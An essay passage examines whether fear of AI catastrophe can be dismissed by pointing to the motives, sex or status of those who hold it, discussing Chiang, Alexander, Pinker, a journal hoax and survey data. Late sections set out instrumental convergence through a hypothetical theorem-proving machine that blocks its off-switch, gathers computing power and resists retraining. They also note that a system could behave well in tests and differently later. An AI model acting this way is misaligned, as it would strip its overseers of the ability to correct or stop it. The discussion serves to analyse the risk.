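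White, Vavova and Srinivasan would let a critic draw different conclusions from a belief's origin. White holds that learning the origin gives little reason for doubt beyond the fact that other people disagree. Vavova holds that believers should become less confident in proportion to the independent evidence that they have made a mistake. Srinivasan doubts that any general principle lets the critic infer from a belief's origin that the believer lacks knowledge. None of them would let the critic conclude that a belief is false just because its origin is unrelated to whether it is true.

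### How much a discredited warning is worth

A belief can lose its support without being false, and some arithmetic makes this easier to see. Suppose that, before hearing from any expert, you think a certain risk has a 10% probability of being serious. Imagine 1,000 such risks, 100 of them serious and 900 not.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible risks are serious, and a careful expert warns about 50 of those and 90 of the other 900. She is then five times as likely to warn about a serious risk as about one of the others (50% versus 10%). Of her 140 warnings, 50 are right, so a risk she warns about has about a 36% probability of being serious.

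Now suppose she is biased and warns much more freely, flagging 60 of the serious risks and 450 of the others. She is only 1.2 times as likely to warn about a risk when it is serious, so her warning raises the probability that it is serious from 10% to about 12%.

| Expert | Warnings about 100 serious risks | Warnings about 900 others | Ratio of warning rates | Probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
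| Careful | 50 | 90 | 5 | 36% |
| Biased | 60 | 450 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Warns regardless of the facts | 50 | 450 | 1 | 10% |
| Warns more often when there is no danger | 25 | 450 | 0.5 | 5% |

If you had assumed the expert was careful and then learned about her bias, your estimate should drop from 36% to 12%. That drop undoes most of the increase her warning caused, but it doesn't refute the warning, even though it can feel that way. Even if her warnings turn out to be worthless, you return to 10%, your estimate before she spoke. A critic who wants to push you below 10% needs either evidence about the risk itself or an expert like the one in the last row, whose warnings are a sign of safety. Klement calls this an anti-reliable process, and such experts are rare.

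The 10% has to come from a source without the same bias, though. If you got it from other people who share the bias, you should revise it too.

The direction of the bias also matters. An expert with a strong motive to keep quiet might warn about only 20 of the serious risks and 9 of the others. One of her warnings would raise the probability that a risk is serious from 10% to 69%. Whether researchers who work for AI companies are more like her or the expert biased toward warning depends on whether warnings of doom cost their employers money or bring it in. Commentators disagreed about this in September 2026.

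### Testimony and argument

The table is about people who rely on an expert's word. This is very common, since most of what we believe comes from other people, as Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. When the expert gives her reasons, a listener can check them, and the more of them he can check, the less it matters who offered them. Mr Bulver's character doesn't matter to his claim about triangles, because anyone can follow the proof. A bare number comes with no reasons to check, so the listener has to rely on the judgment of whoever produced it.

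The case for AI existential risk rests partly on arguments whose soundness does not depend on anyone's motives. Instrumental convergence is one example. Anyone can ask whether a system built to prove theorems would prove fewer theorems if someone unplugged it, and whether a system that could work this out would act on it.

Most readers have to take on trust the claim that developers see what a system does but not what produces the behaviour. But thousands of engineers use the technology and differ in their views of the risk, so a reader need not rely on the people who are most alarmed. Reports that models have hacked into real companies during tests are also testimony, but the events they describe leave records and have victims, so other people can look into them.

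Forecasts of how capable AI will become, and how soon, rest partly on the public record of past progress and partly on judgment about how far to extend the trend.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is mostly testimony. A reader could accept that each of the four steps might happen and still not know why the probability should be 10% rather than 1% or 60%. To the extent that people adopt the number because it is Hubinger's, it is fair to ask about his incentives and record. Jacob Coxon's statement that executives are more frightened in private than they admit depends even more on testimony, since readers have only his word for it.

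Checking an argument also takes judgment, so this sorting is less tidy than it looks. The participants in Vavova's experiment read the data for themselves, and the hidden cues still distorted their reading. A critic could say that worried men have likewise gone through the argument with care, but that their unease about rivals makes each step look more plausible than it is. Small distortions compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 6% chance that all four hold. If anxiety raises each figure to 80%, the result is about 41%.

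If there is good evidence of such a bias, the men can't answer it by saying they have checked the argument and found it sound, because the critic is questioning their ability to check it. They can instead ask people who don't share the bias to check it. If those people find the steps about as plausible, the bias hasn't distorted the men's judgment much. A bare estimate can't be checked this way because it has no steps for others to go through.

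### Duncan's reference check

The software engineer Ian Duncan drew a similar distinction in October 2026. Readers had complained that his post the month before, about the people who warn of AI catastrophe, was one long ad hominem. Duncan (2026) replied in *Who Owns the Machines?* that "a reference check is not an ad hominem". He wrote that the people he calls the AI-doom movement claim both that they are the ones to trust with keeping AI safe and that AI is very likely to kill everyone. Duncan thinks their record bears on the first claim, and he says he is happy to argue about the second on the merits.

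This seems right to me, because anyone who asks for a position of trust is asking other people to rely on their judgment, and their record is some of the best evidence of how good that judgment is. Duncan mentions that the community's main training organization admitted it had lent legitimacy to a man who faced credible allegations of abuse, and had responded inadequately. That is relevant if the same people want to design safeguards for everyone else.

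The reference check also applies to bare probability estimates. Duncan calls these numbers "vibes with a percent sign" because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. If he is right, an estimate rests on little except the judgment of the person who gives it, so it makes sense to ask how good that judgment has been. His complaint also applies to his own view that extinction by AI is too improbable for society to build its policies around, since he has no more past cases to go on than Hubinger has.

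A community's track record also has to be relevant to the claim being judged. Mishandling allegations of abuse is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence about whether someone can forecast technology. Duncan acknowledges that the community's members correctly expected AI to become very powerful when this sounded unhinged. He replies that many people in 1995 correctly predicted that the internet would be enormous, and that some of them also expected it to bring a golden age of informed democratic debate. This is a fair reason to give the community's correct forecast less weight, but not to ignore it.

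Duncan also asks how independent these people are of one another. He imagines someone who works closely with about 150 people in each job, changes jobs every few years, and so has 600 former colleagues after a decade. If each of those has 600 more, that makes 360,000, roughly the whole engineering workforce of the San Francisco Bay Area. He admits that this calculation ignores how much these circles overlap. His concern is with outside oversight of AI companies, but the same problem applies to warnings. Two careful experts like the one in the table, who reached their views separately, should together raise your estimate from 10% to about 74%. If the second only repeats what she heard from the first, your estimate should rise only to 36%. A long list of worried researchers may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, and a critic can make this point without mentioning their sex.

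The reference check stops applying once someone has stated an argument that readers can assess for themselves. A bad record might still be a reason to skip the argument, since there are more arguments about AI than anyone has time for, but skipping it doesn't show that it fails. A record is what a particular person has said and done, so being a man doesn't count as one. "Privileged white men" covers millions of people whose records have little in common, including many who think the risk from AI is negligible.

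### What the origin claim would need

To use the origin claim as a debunking argument, a critic would first have to show that men's fears or desires cause the belief, and roughly how strongly. She needs evidence of those fears other than the warnings themselves. If the only sign that Hawking felt threatened is that he warned about AI, the explanation is circular. Vavova's imaginary experimenters could blame the hidden cues because they had a comparison group that never saw the cues. The critic would need some comparison too, such as a survey comparing people who have more status to lose with people who have less.

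She would also have to show that this influence would have produced the same alarm whether or not the danger was real. McCorduck's explanation partly meets this condition. The alarm she describes does depend on how capable AI is likely to become, but a brilliant, perfectly safe machine would threaten the men's status as much as a dangerous one. If she is right, their alarm is no guide to the most disputed parts of the argument, harmful goals and the loss of control.

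Finally, the belief must have no support that is independent of these men's judgment. This is the hardest condition to establish, because the four-step argument is in print and people with no status at stake can read it. The critic would have to explain what is wrong with the argument, or show that everyone who finds it plausible is under the same influence. Explaining the error would refute the argument, and the psychology would then explain why clever men missed it. If she can't explain what is wrong, she may still have shown that Hawking and Musk had no good reason for their alarm, but a woman who has never heard of either of them and worries because she has worked through the argument would have no reason to change her mind.

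## Can every belief about AI be explained away like this?

Critics who explain the fear of AI seldom have a survey or a comparison group to support the explanation. They usually argue from a resemblance between the machine people fear and the people who fear it. Katherine Cross argued this way about Musk in 2018, and Ted Chiang had done so a few months earlier. Chiang writes about capitalists, not men, but he also infers a motive from a likeness. Finding such a likeness proves very little if anyone can find one for any belief.

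### A devil in their own image

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed, starts from Musk's example of an AI given the job of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and eventually decides that the best plan is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this sounds absurd to most people, and asks why so many technologists take it seriously. He answers that they already know organizations that behave like this, because tech start-ups pursue growth single-mindedly, try to destroy their competitors and ignore the damage. He concludes that technologists created "a devil in their own image" when they imagined a superintelligence.

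Chiang also gives reasons for doubt that don't depend on anyone's unconscious. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints passages in which he writes that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could equally well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves abstract theorems. He also used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human and yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Readers can assess these arguments directly. For example, instrumental convergence would apply to the theorem-prover too, and a machine could ask whether its plan was a good idea and answer yes, judging by its own goal.

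The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts that the imagined AI resembles a company but explains the resemblance differently. Both are optimizers, systems that push relentlessly towards one goal, as evolution does towards reproduction. An optimizer can have plenty of information about what people value but no incentive to act on it. Facebook, he writes, "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline. If Alexander is right, the machine would resemble a corporation whether or not any technologist was projecting. He compares Chiang's reasoning to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concluding that nobody will ever build such a plant.

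The likeness may even help the case for existential risk from AI. A company that harms people because it has no incentive to protect them is a real example of something more capable than any individual, with goals that differ from what people want. People who make that case expect something similar from machines.

### Black holes, chain reactions and DNA

Alexander's main objection is that people can find resemblances like Chiang's anywhere, and he makes up several to show it. By the same reasoning, Einstein could have imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the humanities. Physicists could have believed in chain reactions because they were living in one, which ran from Enrico Fermi's discoveries about atoms to Leo Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, the project Roosevelt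 set up, and the ruin of two Japanese cities. James Watson and Francis Crick could have come up with a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. And Chiang could think the people worried about AI are peddling science fiction because he writes it himself.

Black holes exist, chain reactions happen, and DNA is a double helix. The resemblances were there, and the theories were true anyway.

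Some arithmetic shows what the parodies do to Chiang's evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a group's fear is projection. Suppose also that a clever essayist could find a striking likeness in 95 of 100 cases of projection, and in 90 of 100 cases without it. When the essayist finds one, your estimate should rise from 20% to about 21%. If likenesses turned up in only 10 of the 100 cases without projection, the same discovery would raise it to about 70%. So the value of a likeness depends on how rare likenesses are when nobody is projecting, and Alexander's parodies suggest that they are very common. (Even the 70% would be about the origin of the fear, and the danger could still be real.)

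The parodies are not as good as the original, though. People often do expect unfamiliar things to behave like familiar ones, but nobody has any reason to think that working with a colleague makes people see spirals. One reader of the blog complained that Alexander kept restating Chiang's argument in a silly form and then refuting the silly version, a method that also works against correct arguments. The complaint is partly fair, but the parodies do show that a likeness needs other evidence to support it. Chiang's argument would be stronger, for example, if the people who ran the most ruthless companies were also the most afraid of AI.

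Alexander checks one such prediction himself. If the fear grew out of Silicon Valley's habits, it should have started there. He points out that it came from Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago. The philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. This is strong evidence against the idea that the Valley invented the fear, but weaker evidence against Chiang, who asks why technologists find the scenario convincing when most people don't. A billionaire could pick up the worry from an Oxford philosopher and still believe it for a bad reason.

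Alexander thinks this fallback would leave Chiang with a hopelessly weak argument. Many Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, but nobody concludes that global warming is a projection of Hollywood's guilt. Alexander says that conclusion seems sillier than the one about AI only because readers already accept that global warming is real.

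Alexander's warning about projection comes from his own practice. A patient says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself and finds it more comfortable to attribute the hatred to her husband. The husband then turns out to be abusing the children. Alexander is very reluctant to assume that patients are projecting unless he knows them very well, whereas Chiang attributed projection to an entire region of California. A wrong diagnosis can also do harm, because nobody checks on the children if everyone accepts that the mother is projecting.

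### Was Chiang arguing about AI at all?

Several commenters on Slate Star Codex thought Alexander missed the point. One wrote that Chiang's argument was really about capitalism, which Chiang thinks is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. Such an argument leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Another commenter suggested that everyone be friends and worry about both. Other outlets read the essay similarly. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), for example, presented it as being about whether predatory capitalism might destroy life on Earth.

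This reading fits most of what Chiang wrote. If he is only using the strawberry-picker to show what is wrong with start-ups, it doesn't matter whether the strawberry-picker could exist, and the psychologizing objection doesn't apply. He also wrote that he was far more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon, a reasonable worry on any view of AI.

But one passage doesn't fit this reading. Chiang grants that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine, and adds that this doesn't mean they "reflect a real threat". That is true, but he then writes that the fears reflect "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue." This puts a fact about technologists in place of the threat, much as the word "just" does in the *New Statesman* line about patriarchy's fear of itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Chiang's stories, also took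 the essay to be about AI. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, Häggström (2018) summarizes its conclusion as being that only capitalism poses a real danger, because capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not yet. He calls this a non sequitur. Chiang's case against Silicon Valley would have been just as strong without the passage.

### A parody for expert reviewers

Alexander's readers knew he was joking about black holes, but later in 2018 two reviewers for an academic journal read a psychological explanation of the fear of AI without knowing that its authors thought it was nonsense.

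Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose spent ten months writing 20 papers with absurd or unethical conclusions for journals in gender studies and related fields. They wrote one of them, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, as "Stephanie Moore", a scholar they had invented, and sent it to the journal *Feminist Theory*.

The paper takes from the philosopher Luce Irigaray the idea of a "masculine imaginary", a linear, logical and destructive way of thinking that silences women. It then argues as follows:

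1. Men are building this way of thinking into AI, so a superintelligence would be a patriarchy with unlimited power.
2. Safety researchers make matters worse, because they want to control the machine, and it will learn from them to control others.
3. Powerful men see in such a machine what it would mean to be subjugated themselves, "and they are afraid".
4. The remedy is to bring feminist theories of knowledge into AI research, along with empathy. Frankenstein's creature, after all, became violent because people rejected it.

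The paper's summary goes further, arguing that AI should learn "irrationalist knowledges" and then take control of humanity. This is odd, because the paper attacks at length the philosopher Émile Torres's proposal for a benevolent machine ruler.

The third step, the origin claim, is very close to what Cross published in earnest that same year. Katrine Kielos-Marçal stated it in a single line of a 2024 essay.

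The journal replied on 17 July 2018, inviting the author to revise and resubmit. According to its letter, two experts had reviewed the paper, felt that it was "a strong piece" and suggested minor revisions. The only comments were requests to shorten the paper and follow the journal's requirements. The journal never accepted it, because the hoax came to light first. The hoaxers reported in Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018) that journals had accepted seven of their 20 papers, that they had given up on six, and that seven, including this one, were still unresolved.

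This is good evidence that the two reviewers did a poor job. For example, the paper quotes Steven Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI project an alpha-male psychology onto it. In the next paragraph, it lists Pinker among the thinkers who are concerned about AI risk and project the masculine imaginary. A reviewer who knew the debate should have noticed this contradiction.

The hoax is much weaker evidence about gender studies as a whole. The hoaxers acknowledge that their study was not "particularly controlled". They sent no equally bad papers to journals in economics or medicine, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the field and how much to ordinary careless reviewing. They also say that most scholarship is sound and that their project doesn't show that academia is corrupt.

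The hoax has no bearing on whether the origin claim is true. Rejecting the claim because three hoaxers made it as a joke would be committing the genetic fallacy. People trying to write nonsense can write something true, perhaps because they underestimated the idea they were mocking. If the journal had published the paper, that wouldn't have made the claim true either.

The hoax does support Alexander's point that such explanations are easy to produce. The hoaxers describe their method as choosing an absurd or unethical conclusion and then bending the existing literature to support it. They finished a paper about every thirteen days, and all their citations were real. If people who think an explanation is ridiculous can write a version that experts call strong, then an explanation's apparent strength is little evidence that it is true.

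The dispute that followed was also partly about motives. The hoaxers predicted that critics would call them bigots who wanted to preserve their privilege. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) answered on a London School of Economics blog that the project was not apolitical and that readers had to see it as part of a longer history of attacks on the study of gender, sexuality and race. They may well be right, and that is a reason to check the hoaxers' account carefully, but it doesn't excuse the reviewers for missing the mistake about Pinker.

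### Greed, trauma and denial

People on every side of the AI debate explain their opponents' beliefs. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who thinks the fear of extinction is closer to science fiction than to science, listed motives for promoting it in his Halloween letter for The Batch (2024). He says large companies want governments to burden their competitors with regulation, and entrepreneurs want to impress investors with a technology so powerful that it could destroy the world. In his account, warnings also attract attention, let people play the saviour, and create business for companies that help others comply with new rules. Ng also suggests that someone could become an alarmist without planning to, by making a mild warning, receiving praise, making a stronger one, and then feeling obliged to stay consistent with what they have said.

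All of this probably happens. But Ng takes for granted in the letter that the warnings are exaggerated, and the motives he lists could not show that they are. He more or less admits this at the end, where he writes that it is hard to guess why any particular person acts as they do, and that arguments about the substance "ultimately carry the most weight."

In a later letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng says he respects people who sincerely worry about extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is suspicious of organizations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. When such a group argues against AI, he considers the argument, but he also asks whether the group's position is consistent or whether it promotes any concern that might sway people. This is a better way to consider motives because it relies on what the group has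 said and done in public. If a campaign switches from extinction to data centres as soon as a poll shows that data centres worry people more, that is a reason to trust its judgment less on both.

Others trace the fear to childhood. One theory in online discussions of AI risk is that many very clever people suffered trauma before they could speak, that the pain colours their whole picture of reality, and that predicting the end of the world is their way of crying. When a reader called this Bulverism, the person who proposed it denied that it was a way to make everyone who disagreed wrong. They hoped to name clear signs that would show whether the theory was right or wrong, and to check them later. That is the right response to the charge, though the signs still had to be found. Another reader pointed out that people outside this community also predict disaster from AI. Their argument isn't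 wrong just because some traumatized people also make it.

This explanation goes further than most, because it implies that the people it describes can't judge their own argument. If they object, they are doing what the theory predicts. William Dowling made the same complaint about psychoanalysts who attribute any doubt about Freud to denial.

Skepticism about AI progress can also be explained away as denial. In *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg asks why so many people believe that AI progress has stalled and that the boom is just another bubble. He thinks society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

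In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objects that Rosenberg confuses denialism, the rejection of established facts, with denial, a common reaction to discomfort. Showing that people feel uncomfortable doesn't show that they have rejected any facts. Stevens also complains that Rosenberg names none of the denialists. He calls the tactic "poisoning the well", which means turning an audience against people before it has heard them.

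Rosenberg was right that AI had not stalled, but the evidence for this is what AI systems have done. The public's grief would not be evidence for it, even if he had measured that grief.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk handles this better. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he also accuses sceptics of denial and calls their view "cope", but he follows the order C.S. Lewis asked for and first responds to three of their claims: that AI is incompetent, that it merely predicts the next word, and that it will have little effect on the economy. He replies to the second, for example, that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in seconds will change the world however it works. His replies may fail, but readers can examine them.

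Rosenberg and Pamela McCorduck use almost the same motive to explain opposite beliefs. McCorduck says the fear of being outshone makes famous men exaggerate the danger of AI, while Rosenberg says it makes the public underestimate AI. Both could be right, since the same fear can make one person panic and another ignore the threat. But if wounded pride can lead people to either belief, we can't tell from it which mistake someone has made, or whether they have made one.

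Writers also explain the fear itself in different ways. McCorduck attributes it to status, Chiang to capitalism, Ng to incentives and others to early trauma. Each explanation could be true of some people, but at most one can be the main reason why people in general fear AI. Each seemed plausible to whoever proposed it, so most explanations that seem plausible in this debate must be wrong as general accounts.

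### Who worries about AI?

The origin claim does at least make predictions. If the fear of AI is distinctively male, men should worry more than women.

White men usually worry less than other people about dangers besides AI. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz surveyed 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite people in the United States for *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994). White women rated the risks much higher than white men did, but nonwhite women and men gave similar ratings. Researchers came to call the difference between white men and everyone else the "white male effect". In *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), Finucane, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues note that the earlier result came mainly from about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. This suggests a social or political cause, because a biological one should affect more than a minority of white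 men. In their own national survey, white men stood apart again, although the differences between groups were more complicated than the earlier study had suggested.

So it would be surprising if white men were unusually frightened of AI just because they are white men. But McCorduck blamed a threat to their status, and research on the white male effect is compatible with that explanation. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, argues that people form views of risk that protect the social roles they value. White men who gain status from a dangerous activity will tend to think it is safe, but they can be alarmed by other things. A 2012 post by the Cultural Cognition Project argues that men look fearless only if researchers leave out the risks that scare them, such as the harm that some white men expect from high taxes on business.

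A critic could add AI to the list of things that scare powerful men, but the theory would fit just as well if those men thought AI was safe, since many of them owe their standing to building it. To test the theory on AI, someone would have to say in advance which men have more to lose than to gain from it, and then see whether those men worry more.

Surveys about AI find that women worry somewhat more than men. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports on 5,119 American adults, whom it surveyed in February 2026:

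| View | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years | 43% | 36% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 58% |

Pew adds that similar differences appear in surveys of AI experts. But these questions are about AI in general, and someone could think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or deepfakes.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* comes closer to the right question, because it measured fear of a "cybernetic revolt". Women scored 3.10 on average and men 2.95, a tiny gap compared with the variation within each sex. A randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time. The result is also statistically fragile, because the study compared the sexes on nine measures and this gap only just reached statistical significance. Still, it does not support the idea that men fear a machine takeover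 more than women do.

The same study found that men were slightly more anxious than women about machines replacing them at work (2.95 against 2.83), which looks a little like the anxiety McCorduck described. If such anxiety were the main cause of the fear of revolt, one would expect men to score higher on that fear too, but they scored lower. This is only a hint, because group averages can't show what goes on in any one person.

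Sex doesn't predict much about how concerned people are about AI. *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.) describes a study of 403 Americans in October 2025 that asked about 16 possible problems, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. Women were slightly more concerned overall, but sex, age, income, politics and eight other traits together accounted for only 8% of the variation between people. The belief that AI will cause human extinction also isn't confined to a few rich men. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Few of them seemed very worried about it, judging by the 6% of voters who named AI as one of their two top issues.

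Some well-known women take the risk seriously too. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), the musician Grimes signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 15%. Women have also made the arguments themselves. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, argued in 2022 that without specific countermeasures, the easiest way to build very powerful AI would probably lead to an AI takeover. Even the hoax paper, in support of the claim that superintelligence may arrive this century, cites a survey of AI experts whose lead author was Katja Grace.

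A critic might reply that these women absorbed the belief from the men around them. Perhaps some did, but the critic would need evidence. Otherwise the critic can count men's worry as proof that the fear is male and women's worry as proof that it has spread, so no survey could count against the claim.

The surveys don't help the defenders of AI risk arguments much either. If more women than men fear AI, that isn't evidence that the danger is real, just as men's fear wouldn't be evidence that it is imaginary. But the surveys do show that many people who believe AI is dangerous are neither men, nor rich, nor the smartest person in the room, and McCorduck's explanation doesn't cover them.

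## Does the case for AI risk assume a male kind of mind?

Steven Pinker thinks that people who expect an AI to seize power have imagined it with the mind of a domineering man. This is a claim about the content of their argument, and the psychologizing objection doesn't rebut it. Whether the claim is right depends on whether the argument for existential risk requires the AI to have such a mind.

### Pinker's argument

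In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Pinker's reply, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), starts from the computational theory of mind, which holds that a mind stores its beliefs as information, thinks by processing that information, and pursues what it wants through feedback, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. He accepts that on this theory a machine could in principle exceed the human mind. His argument depends on the fact that the theory also treats thinking and wanting as separate parts of a mind.

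He asks why an AI would deliberately disable the safeguards its builders had given it. With the unstated fourth step filled in, his answer is:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Dominating others is a goal, so a mind can be highly intelligent and not have it.
3. Some people have it because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate.
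4. AI systems don't share that history, so their intelligence gives us no reason to expect them to want to rule.
5. People who expect it anyway have projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself.

Readers can check the first four steps without knowing anything about the people who fear AI. Katrine Kielos-Marçal attributed the fear to patriarchy and did not address the argument, whereas Pinker names an assumption and gives reasons for thinking it false. He states his diagnosis before those reasons, but C.S. Lewis's complaint was about critics who give no reasons.

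The argument does refute a popular analogy, which Pinker describes in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. According to the analogy, people used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated others, so a smarter machine will do the same to us. Anyone who rests the case for AI risk on this analogy has to explain why a machine would share the conquerors' motives, and Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't explain them. Films about robots that rise up against their masters also leave those motives unexplained.

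### "Along female lines"

Pinker then calls it "telling" that many "techno-prophets" don't consider whether AI will naturally develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate civilization.

With this remark, Pinker hints that the prophets missed the possibility because of who they are. He would need the same sort of evidence for this as anyone else who makes the origin claim, and he offers none. But his argument about goals doesn't need the remark, since in his 2019 essay he makes the same argument about "a certain species of primate" without mentioning men or women. The alpha-male line appears only in the editor's introduction, as a quotation from him. Pinker used the gendered wording again in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, where he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust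 for domination".

The remark is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Natural selection shaped women's minds too. If an AI has no appetite for dominance because natural selection didn't shape it, then it also lacks whatever makes most women and men unwilling to kill strangers. A machine can have no desire to annihilate innocents and still be dangerous, as a table saw is. People need a very capable machine to have a desire not to harm them, and by Pinker's first step, intelligence alone won't give it one.

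### The forecast of slow progress

The 2015 essay also mentions a danger unrelated to dominance. An AI might be so good at achieving one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would override the others, such as human safety. This danger is much closer to the four-step argument than a robot uprising is, because the harm comes from a machine pursuing its task.

Pinker answered this worry without talking about alpha males. He said that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", that people still predicted human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as they always had, and that engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards, using only the common sense that went into designing food processors and space heaters. He also thought there would probably never be enough economic motivation to duplicate the human mind.

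This forecast is out of date. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) points out that the leading AI companies now openly aim to build AI that can do anything a person can. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the proof in a list of recent events.

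Pinker's forecast about the speed of AI progress was wrong, but he could still be right that intelligence brings no lust for power. He had relied on slow progress, however, to answer the worry that a machine might disregard human safety while pursuing its task. Without it, his answer rests only on trust in ordinary engineering caution.

### A machine that only wants theorems

The usual reply to Pinker is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence in 2012. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) explains it by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only as steps towards something else. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost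 any final goal. The paper lists self-preservation, gaining resources, becoming smarter and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

Some arithmetic shows how this works. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as it can within a year. It proves 1,000 a day, and its owners intend to switch it off after ten days. It compares four plans:

| Plan | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Work until the owners switch it off | 10,000 |
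| Spend a day getting ten times the computing power, then work for nine days | 90,000 |
| Spend a day making sure nobody can switch it off, then work for the rest of the year | 364,000 |
| Spend two days doing both, then work for the rest of the year | 3,630,000 |

The machine picks the last plan because that plan produces the most theorems. It doesn't resent its owners or enjoy being in charge. If it were maximizing tonnes of steel instead, it would rank the plans in the same order.

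Resisting the owners doesn't need good odds either. Suppose the owners switch the machine off at once if the attempt fails, before it has proved anything. The third plan still yields more theorems on average than the first if its chance of working is above about 3%.

The other instrumental goals on the list follow in the same way. The machine could prove more theorems with better methods, so it has a reason to improve itself. If its owners retrained it to compose music, it would stop proving theorems, so judged by its present goal, retraining is as bad as being switched off.

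In this story, people come to harm because they use electricity and land that computers need, and because the owners might try again to switch the machine off.

In the 2019 essay, Pinker names "dominating rivals and amassing resources" as goals that evolution bundled with human reasoning. The theorem-prover has no use for rivals, but it could use more computers to prove more theorems. Evolution may explain why people enjoy being rich, but a machine can use resources without enjoying them. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. Getting computers and blocking the off-switch are both means, so by his definition a more intelligent machine is more likely to think of them.

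Readers discussing the 2022 debate also made this reply in the Alignment Forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. One complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another guessed that he hadn't read about it, but the reply doesn't depend on whether he had.

### A premise that both sides accept

Pinker's first step, that intelligence doesn't supply goals, is also a premise of his opponents' argument. They call it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Pinker correctly infers that a brilliant machine need not want to rule people, and his opponents correctly infer that it need not care about them. A machine that only wants to prove theorems is an example of both points.

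In 2019 Pinker addressed a version of the danger that involves no will to power, in which people give an AI a goal and it pursues the goal regardless of side effects. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. One of Pinker's examples is an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on people being clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also depend on the machine being brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He writes that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends.

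The point about stupidity is a good answer to the Midas story, if the story is about a machine that misunderstands an order, but a poor one to the theorem-prover, which may understand that its owners want to live. Pinker himself wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and knowing what somebody wants is likewise not the same as wanting it too. A machine can balance human safety against theorems only if human safety is already one of its goals.

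His point about testing is harder to dismiss. He notes that industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, because societies learned from accidents and changed their designs. Engineers who test AI systems will find many faults in the same way. Defenders of the four-step argument reply that an AI system, unlike a table saw, may behave well in tests but differently once it is more capable.

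### How closely do real systems resemble it?

The table rests on substantial assumptions about the machine: that it compares plans by their results over a whole year, that no number of theorems is enough for it, that it has no other goal, and that it can carry out all four plans.

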